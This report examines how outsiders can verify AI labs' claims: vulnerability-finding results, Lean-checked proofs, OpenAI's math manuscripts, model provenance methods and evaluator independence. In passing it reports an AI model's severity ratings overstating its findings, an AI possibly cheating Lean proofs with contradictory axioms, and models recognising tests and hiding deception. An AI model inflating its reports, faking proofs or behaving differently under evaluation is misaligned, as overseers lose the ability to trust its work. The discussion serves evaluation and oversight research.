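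Epoch AI, which had tested Mythos Preview before its launch, then gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The analysis combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). The ranges overlap, and some of the scores came from the labs. Even so, this is much better evidence than ten runs of one simulation, and it supports Anthropic's claim about exploits.

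The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations published in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but they had also begun searching much harder, many using free credits from Anthropic. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

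This division matters because the two sides were often arguing about different skills, so both could be right. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic limited the release mainly because the model could build complete attacks. Fort and Stenberg mostly tested whether it was unusually good at finding flaws.

### Fewer serious flaws than the model reported

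Epoch AI's kind words about severity have not aged well. As more people checked the model's findings, they agreed with its ratings less often:

| Date in 2026 | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's contractors | 198 reports | Same severity as the model's rating in 89% |
| May | Six security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic | 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical | 90.6% real; 62.4% high or critical |
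| May | curl's maintainers | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1, of low severity |
| About September | Maintainers of many open-source projects | Findings that both they and Claude had rated | 51.3% high or critical, compared with Claude's 91.5% |
| November | curl's maintainers | 45 vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service | 5 vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs |

The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and he used Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software. The ledger listed 2,736 of 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity couldn't reconcile the ledger with Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 421 fixes.

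The low number of fixes is only weak evidence that the flaws aren't real. Reviewers check many of the findings before maintainers hear of them, although by late May Anthropic had passed on 1,129 unchecked bugs to maintainers who asked for them. Volunteers then have to write the fixes, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The gap in severity ratings is stronger evidence. Maintainers know which parts of a program an attacker can reach, though they also have some reason to play down flaws in their own work. Even so, Anthropic's April estimate of more than a thousand critical flaws depended on the model's severity ratings being accurate, and later evidence suggests they aren't.

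Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the November results. Anthropic doesn't appear to disclose which model runs OSS-Scanner. Of the service's 45 reports, 41 (91%) described something that needed fixing, about the same as the share of real flaws in May. But curl's team classed only 11% of the reports as vulnerabilities, partly because it had recently raised its threshold. A company can therefore report a low rate of false alarms and still greatly overstate the number of dangerous flaws, depending on what it counts as dangerous.

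### Who changed position

Officials acted before most of this evidence existed. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about AI security before the announcement. Within about a week of it, Trump administration officials were urging banks to test the model, and British financial regulators were assessing the risks. The US government later became stricter. According to Axios, by the end of June it had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 on national security grounds and was negotiating with Anthropic over access to Fable 5. None of these officials seems to have said publicly whether the outside tests influenced them.

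Bruce Schneier, a well-known security researcher, became firmer in his doubts. In an April interview posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, he said the evidence suggested that the model "might not be" a step change. On 8 June, after the AI Security Institute's second round of tests, he accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that the model was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but wrote that it was "just not true" that it found them better than other models. He also complained that Anthropic was withholding data and asking for trust. A reader replied that without the data Schneier couldn't know the claim was untrue either. The reader was right, though Schneier could fairly have said that nobody had shown it to be true.

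In one early post, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus left the question open, arguing that without government oversight nobody could tell real concern from advertising. By the day after the launch, he had decided the claim was "overblown", citing the missing sandbox, the small models and the modest gain over earlier systems. In his later post, he treated the episode as a trick that had worked on the press. He still wanted regulation, as he had since 2023.

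Other people did respond to particular results. After a critic raised the issue, Fort tested the fixed code and published the false alarms, but he kept his view that the surrounding system matters most. Mozilla's engineers had given up on earlier AI code audits because of false alarms, but changed their minds after seeing bugs they could reproduce, starting with those from Opus 4.6. Stenberg went from eager anticipation to doubt in May, when he read the report on his own code, and he has largely remained doubtful. In November he praised the quality of the new findings, but said they were far too readily classed as vulnerabilities and that curl might leave the scanning programme if they remained so trivial.

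## Results that anyone can check without trusting the company

Anthropic kept most of Claude Mythos Preview's findings secret, so outsiders had to rely on its partners, its contractors and software maintainers to judge them. Outsiders can check some other kinds of results themselves. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a little work, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it in a minute. The motives of whoever found the numbers don't matter, because a wrong answer would fail the check.

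Anyone can in principle check a mathematical proof, but proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and no mathematician can personally check every result she relies on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". Claude wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a program do the checking. Users need to trust only a small part of that program, called the kernel (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, lecture notes, 2026), and not whoever wrote the proof.

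### How Lean checks a proof

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean: for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. The word "even" needs a definition, for example that the number equals some whole number added to itself. Common definitions come from Mathlib, a library that human experts check.
2. The author writes a proof. If a is k + k and b is m + m, then their sum is (k + m) + (k + m), which is even. An AI may have tried a thousand bad arguments first, and that makes no difference.
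3. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. The kernel compares every step with the rules of logic and rejects the proof if a single step fails.
5. A person reads the formal statement and decides whether it means what the headline claims.

The kernel can have flaws too. Kevin Buzzard, who checked the Fermat proof, mentions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through. Other people have therefore written their own kernels. Slides from Lean (2026) list several, in different programming languages, and anyone can submit another. To pass every kernel, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw that all of them share.

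An author can also cheat without touching the kernel. If the code begins by assuming that some number is both below 3 and above 5, every statement follows, including false ones. Rute (2025), writing on a forum for Lean users, warned that an AI could cheat in ways like this, though he said it had been rare. A tool called Comparator guards against it. According to Lean's documentation, the user supplies a separate file with the theorem and a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator checks the proof against both. In December 2025 Rute thought the tool was in beta at best and didn't know whether anyone used it. By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing theorem files for it.

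Suppose a false proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all these checks. The doubter from the earlier worked example, who starts out 30% sure, should then be more than 99.9% sure that the formal statement is true, without assuming anything about the company's honesty. But if she thinks there is a 5% chance that the formal statement differs from the advertised one, she should be only about 96% sure of the advertised result, even if a fourth or fifth kernel also checks the proof.

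### Does the formal statement match the headline?

A lecture from Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that a theorem can be mistranslated into Lean, so that "a machine-checked green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem". Buzzard gives the example of two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous because Lean will accept the proof.

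The amount of reading needed to rule out such mistakes varies enormously.

| Theorem | What a person has to read to understand the formal statement |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, misstated | 2 lines |
| OpenAI's result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | 9 lines, using Mathlib's own definition of the function |
| Classification of finite simple groups, by the company Axiom | About 5,600 lines of definitions, among more than 250,000 lines of imported code |
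| The Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. AI wrote the library that contains Axiom's definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument that no group is missing from the list, because if Axiom had defined one wrongly and so left the real one off, the theorem would be false and unprovable. But Axiom could still have proved a weaker theorem if a definition had accidentally let extra groups onto the list.

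### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is including Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and will add more.

By Buzzard's count, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code doesn't always prove the paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, he found about 38, or roughly one in eight, where the code didn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard got the impression that it published before some of the formal versions were finished.

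Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. One outsider had repeated the Lean check of the zeta function result. By mid-November nobody had systematically checked the whole collection, though Buzzard expected the theorems to pass.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised the error had spread and that he expected people to find more.

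None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This does not prove that Lean works, because there was only one original error, and more than half of the papers had no code, so the error would probably have been in one of those by chance. The formal proofs deserve more trust because of how the kernel works. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Errors can also still spread to results that depend on them. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide for every equation of a certain kind whether it has a solution in fractions, and this proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

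### What the denominator adds

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000. Readers can therefore calculate a success rate, which Anthropic's Fermat announcement did not include. The model made progress on 372 problems, or about 9.3%. By OpenAI's account, it fully solved 63% of those 372, which is about 234 problems, or about 5.9% of all those it tried. Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive" but point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

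In its previous release, in August, OpenAI published ten proofs and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems had cost that much without being solved, so the ten proofs could have come from ten attempts or several hundred. A mathematician deciding whether to try the model on her own problem would have learned almost nothing about her chances from that release. October's figures suggest they are about one in eleven if her problem resembles OpenAI's.

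Counting failed attempts also raises the cost of each result. OpenAI said that the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its top subscription service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. There were on average nearly 11 attempts for each of the 372 results. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for something mathematicians may have wanted for decades.

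However, outsiders can't check the 4,000 and have to trust OpenAI about the number of problems and what happened in each attempt. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The zeta function result, among the most important in the release, did not come from the standard procedure, so the average cost doesn't indicate what OpenAI spent on it.

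OpenAI disclosed more than it had to, but that didn't make some mathematicians trust it more. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) began its complaint with "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It accused OpenAI of ignoring an advisory group that had asked AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI had said that it consulted the same group and drew on its advice. Checking proofs in Lean can't settle whether OpenAI should have done the work.

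### Two results in cryptography

Cryptographers have long judged a scheme by inviting people to break it. HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64 reduces that work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a severe loss of security for a signature scheme.

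PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. This is about as good as human confirmation can be, because the designers understood the scheme better than anyone and had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the attack. Their withdrawal does not confirm Anthropic's claim that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000, or show how much the researcher contributed. Willison quotes one prompt that began "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit", so somebody was at least pushing the model to try something harder.

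The second case came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that Lean had checked the proofs.

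A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, nevertheless produced an *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same month. The panel did not need to repeat the kernel's check of the proof. But a bank that uses ML-KEM, one of the US standards, needs to know whether the theorem applies to ML-KEM, and Lean can check that only if someone has stated the question in Lean. The panel concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or its companion ML-DSA. It also expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. Neither the forecast nor the advice can be formally proved, so the bank relies on the panel's judgement and reputation for both.

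NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST chose those standards, so its assurance alone would be less convincing than the panel's, but outsiders can at least read the papers and dispute both assessments. That same week, US officials urged a faster switch to the new methods because of separate discoveries about the cryptography now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Those discoveries are unpublished, so the public has only the officials' word for them.

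### Beyond mathematics

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) writes that anyone could verify OpenAI's August proofs "in minutes", but that verification is less developed in engineering, biotechnology and defence. He wants CAISI to publish a set of tests alongside its classified ones. Taylor helped establish CAISI and now runs an AI company that would probably benefit from a market for verified AI, but he is right about the difference between these fields and mathematics.

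Software falls somewhere in between. In one example from Lean's slides, an AI converted zlib, a widely used file compression program, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. This guarantee is useful and covers every file up to a size limit the user sets. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a program that left files unchanged would also satisfy it. Buyers still have to judge whether the theorem covers what they need.

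Results in biology are much less certain. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

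In his complaint, Mestre assumes that the finding is real, although by early October nobody knew what the system does. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times. Two groups can easily find the same thing in the same public databases. Laboratory work could establish what the enzymes do, but it wouldn't show how the agents came to look for them.

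The evidence on that question is in prompts, logs and training records that Anthropic holds and an auditor could examine. Another remedy is to give credit only for results whose records are disclosed. According to the newsletter *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, the organisers of First Proof, a mathematics challenge for AI, require entrants in its public track to submit the full transcript between person and AI, along with the cost or number of tokens. A complete transcript would have answered most of Mestre's questions about human guidance.

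### Committing to a finding before revealing it

The Copenhagen team could have used a hash to protect its claim to priority without publishing anything. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and the slightest change to the file produces a completely different string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

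Suppose a lab finds a serious flaw in a web browser in April. It writes a report, publishes the report's hash, and tells only the browser's maker. In July, once users have the fix, it publishes the report. Anyone can compute the report's hash and see that it matches the one published in April, so the lab must have had the report by April. Anthropic did this with some of the flaws it attributed to Mythos Preview.

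A hash has to cover something that outsiders can't guess. If the lab commits to the word "yes" or "no", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches, so careful users add a long random string before hashing. A lab can cheat by committing to many things and revealing only the ones that turn out well. For example, it could publish one hash for a prediction that its model will pass a test and another for a prediction that it will fail, then reveal the correct prediction. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes whose contents the lab never reveals. A hash shows only that a document existed by the time the hash was published, so the browser report could still be wrong, or a human could have written it.

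### Proving which model produced a score

A company's benchmark score is harder to check than a proof because it depends on the model that produced it. The disputes over o3 and Llama 4 arose largely because, in each case, the tested version differed from the released one. Several methods could help connect a score to a particular model.

| Method | How it works | What a doubter still has to trust | State in 2026 |
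|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The company publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone runs it | That the company's own score came from those weights | In wide use, though leading labs keep their strongest models closed |
| Secure hardware | The chip certifies which software and which model it has loaded | The chip's maker, and the physical security of the data centre | Available on many chips, but rarely practical for the largest models |
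| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography shows that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model | The cryptography | Far too slow for large models until recently, and improving |
| Recomputation | A second party reruns some of the questions and compares the answers | The second party, which needs access to the model | Prototypes |

Most of these assessments come from *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods. The organisers, who included the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, judged that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful, though many of the techniques weren't ready for large-scale use.

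Rerunning a model to check its answer to a question can produce a different answer, even with every setting fixed. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because they round as they go, the totals can differ slightly. That difference can change one word, which can then change everything after it. A researcher at Harvard presented a prototype that avoids this problem.

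Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign each output, tying it to a specific set of weights. A lab with such signatures could also tell whether an intruder or a disloyal employee had tampered with its model, so it might pay for them even if no customer asked.

All these methods connect an answer to a model, but none of them limits how many attempts a company can make before publishing a result. A lab could test 27 variants, report the score of the luckiest one, and attach a valid cryptographic proof to it.

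### Audrey Tang's proposal for replayable tests

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has combined several of these tools into a plan for AI evaluations that the public could replay. Tang helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023. Tang's complaint is that even when a system card describes careful tests by outside inspectors, the public can't confirm that the inspectors tested the model now on sale, or that the transcript is complete. Two different systems may both be called "Model 4.5". Some software projects solved a similar problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone confirm that a program came from the published code.

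Tang's plan has three steps:

1. The lab publishes a hash of each version of the model as part of its name, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. The lab runs the tests for the system card inside secure hardware, which keeps a complete record that nobody can alter.
3. The lab deposits a copy of the model with a third party, which releases it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are at least as capable in every dangerous area. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcript.

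The most practical step is to make a model give the same answer whenever it receives the same question. A customer could then save 200 questions and answers in June and send the same questions again in December. If even one answer differed, she would know the lab had changed the model or the software around it. Labs would probably have to accept slower or more expensive service, because the additions in the model's calculations would have to happen in a fixed order.

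The second step is limited by secure hardware, which works poorly with the models that people most want to check. A lab could also practise on the same questions elsewhere until it liked the result, then make one official recording. Questions that the lab has never seen would prevent this, but publishing the full transcript would make them unusable for later tests, so the tester might have to keep the transcript sealed until the benchmark is retired.

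The third step works by deterrence, rather like the back-checks in Gujarat. A lab that expects anyone to be able to rerun its tests in two years has a reason to report the results honestly now. But customers who relied on a false score would find out too late, and someone would have to decide when public models had caught up. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs before the release, once they are fast enough.

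The plan leaves open who chooses the test questions. A lab could record a run of an easy benchmark inside perfectly secure hardware and publish the score. Anyone could replay the run to check the score, but customers would learn very little from it.

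## Access, payment and independence of AI evaluators and auditors

If labs shouldn't choose their own test questions, outside evaluators have to choose them. But an evaluator can test a model before its release only with the lab's permission, and usually needs the lab's computing power too. What the lab asks for in return affects how much people should trust the evaluator's report. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that labs arrange such access through individually negotiated contracts and the public rarely sees the terms.

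### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is a partial exception, because it reproduces excerpts from the company's contracts. OpenAI chooses its testers, who sign a non-disclosure agreement. By default, they get models that are ready or intended for release. For some tests, OpenAI gives them more access, such as to a version that answers harmful requests instead of refusing, or to the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). OpenAI offers every tester payment or free use of its models. It says that payment never depends on the result and that some testers decline it.

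Testers have less freedom over what they publish. They must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing any paper or post about their work. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause it published doesn't limit its grounds for refusing. The contract also treats anything a tester produces with a model as confidential if OpenAI hasn't released that model by the time she wants to publish. So if a bad result persuaded OpenAI to shelve a model, the tester would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone why. One milder excerpt lets researchers publish results from any version open to the public and ends most duties of secrecy after two years.

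Even the terms of the contract are confidential, so readers of a favourable report can't easily find out whether an unfavourable one exists. This gives doubters reason to discount the favourable report. OpenAI could remove that reason by publicly listing every evaluation it commissions and whether it approved publication of each.

In some of what OpenAI calls third-party assessment, outsiders review the company's methods without running tests themselves. For example, OpenAI retrained its open model gpt-oss to be dangerous, to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticise its methods instead. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. These reviewers can vouch for the reasoning, but they have to rely on OpenAI's measurements.

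### METR's terms and how they vary

METR is funded by donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. It has never accepted money from the companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. METR's *Updates* report that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to pay for more of its tests of public models. But donations can't buy access to unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developers, and the three without company involvement all tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

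METR's rights also differ between projects. The table compares the terms in three METR reports: the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Project in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored them | Redact its own non-public information, or withdraw without any announcement |
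| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve the whole post |
| Speed of research at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

METR called the pilot a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements in which companies had to approve some of its reports. Three months later, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. So readers can't rely on METR's name alone and have to check the terms under which each report was produced.

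METR was unusually frank about the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have left partway through for any reason, so the public can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR also said that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. That is ordinary caution if METR treated flattering claims the same way. But METR said its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced its decisions, which suggests that it may not have. A reader of the post commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

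Other evaluators depend on the labs in different ways. Epoch AI can do much of its work without a contract because it runs benchmarks on models that anyone can pay to use. But OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, which shows that an evaluator can also lose independence while building a test. Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden abilities, and often needs to read a model's raw reasoning to find them. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, outside evaluators and governments might soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Apollo would itself benefit from such access, but its argument is stronger when a model can recognise tests, as Meta's Muse Spark does.

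The UK government funds the AI Security Institute, so no lab can threaten the institute's budget. But the institute isn't a regulator, and it relies on companies to share unreleased models voluntarily. A company that disliked its reports could stop cooperating, which is also METR's main weakness.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who had access to a model for a week and one who spent a year examining the company's records can both report that they found no problem. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence to place in such a finding.

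| Level | What the auditor relies on | What she can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in single systems | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
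| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with wider checks on systems and procedures | Broader and firmer conclusions about the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived her in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The lab in the earlier example claims an 80% success rate on a certain kind of software task. An auditor at AAL-1 could run the tasks and report a success rate for the model the lab gave her. At AAL-2, she might also find in the lab's records that it had tried 27 variants and advertised only the highest-scoring one. She would need AAL-4 access to rule out that the lab had shown her false records. Every audit available today therefore assumes some honesty from the company, an assumption many doubters question.

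Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on anyone moving between an auditor and a lab. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures, although a company could correct factual errors before publication. They would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse automatically when those conditions changed, for instance when the lab updated the model. The public might see only a summary, but the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report.

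A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, and Brundage founded an institute devoted to AI verification. These organisations would gain work and influence if governments adopted the plan, but accreditation would also expose them to more scrutiny, so the proposal isn't simply self-serving.

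### When the client pays the auditor

The paper doesn't settle who should pay for audits, but it calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Credit rating agencies have used a similar arrangement since the 1970s, when the companies that issued bonds began to pay for ratings in place of investors. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. An agency that refused the top rating could have lost the client to a competitor, but fees don't explain all of the downgrades. The agencies also used poor models, and few people foresaw how far house prices would fall.

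The American model for an auditor of auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The board inspects audits and can fine or bar the firms responsible, but companies still pay their own auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had too little evidence for part of its opinion. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 20 years of inspections still haven't made audits reliably good.

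The board's inspections resemble the back-checks in the Gujarat experiment. That experiment also stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, which the American reform did not do.

### Desks and badges for evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both offered to let evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and that Anthropic would do so whatever its competitors did. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that on 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI, along with the right to publish their findings.

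The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's institute, answered on 18 September with an open letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI, signed it along with dozens of others. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the conditions:

1. Evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors.
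2. They can speak to the board and other governing bodies.
3. They are free to publish their results, and the company can't retaliate.
4. Each lab admits several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

Forum members were in effect setting the terms of their own future work, but most of the conditions address weaknesses METR had already admitted in its pilot.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator the same day. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, an AI company Accenture had bought in January, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic would be paying the firm while itself saying that pooled or government money would be better.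 Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other customer, according to Constantin.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole could pass that test. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in fees, that would add only about 0.3% a year. But Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, and it was still one of the biggest clients of the Houston office that audited it, where people had the most to lose. A doubter should therefore ask how much of Faculty's work, and how many of its managers' bonuses, depend on Anthropic.

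OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was vaguer than Altman's promise. It said that outside groups would assess models during training, not just before launch, which would be an improvement. But it named no partner and set no terms of access, saying only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. In October, METR recorded that outside testers whom OpenAI had given deep access had published shortcomings they found there.

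### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

By mid-October, six METR employees were working at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings. Both reports were right, and METR's first large study under such access showed how much the power to require redactions can matter.

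METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Nobody could answer that without access to Anthropic's internal records and to models that only Anthropic uses. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a person-year, which is large for an AI evaluation but small for a company of Anthropic's size.

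METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

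Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, because details of how a lab speeds up its research would be valuable to its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that the redactions were large, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. This tells readers who trust METR a good deal but gives others little to check. The secrecy had mattered less earlier in the year, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR found only five redactions and thought that disclosing those passages would hardly have helped the public.

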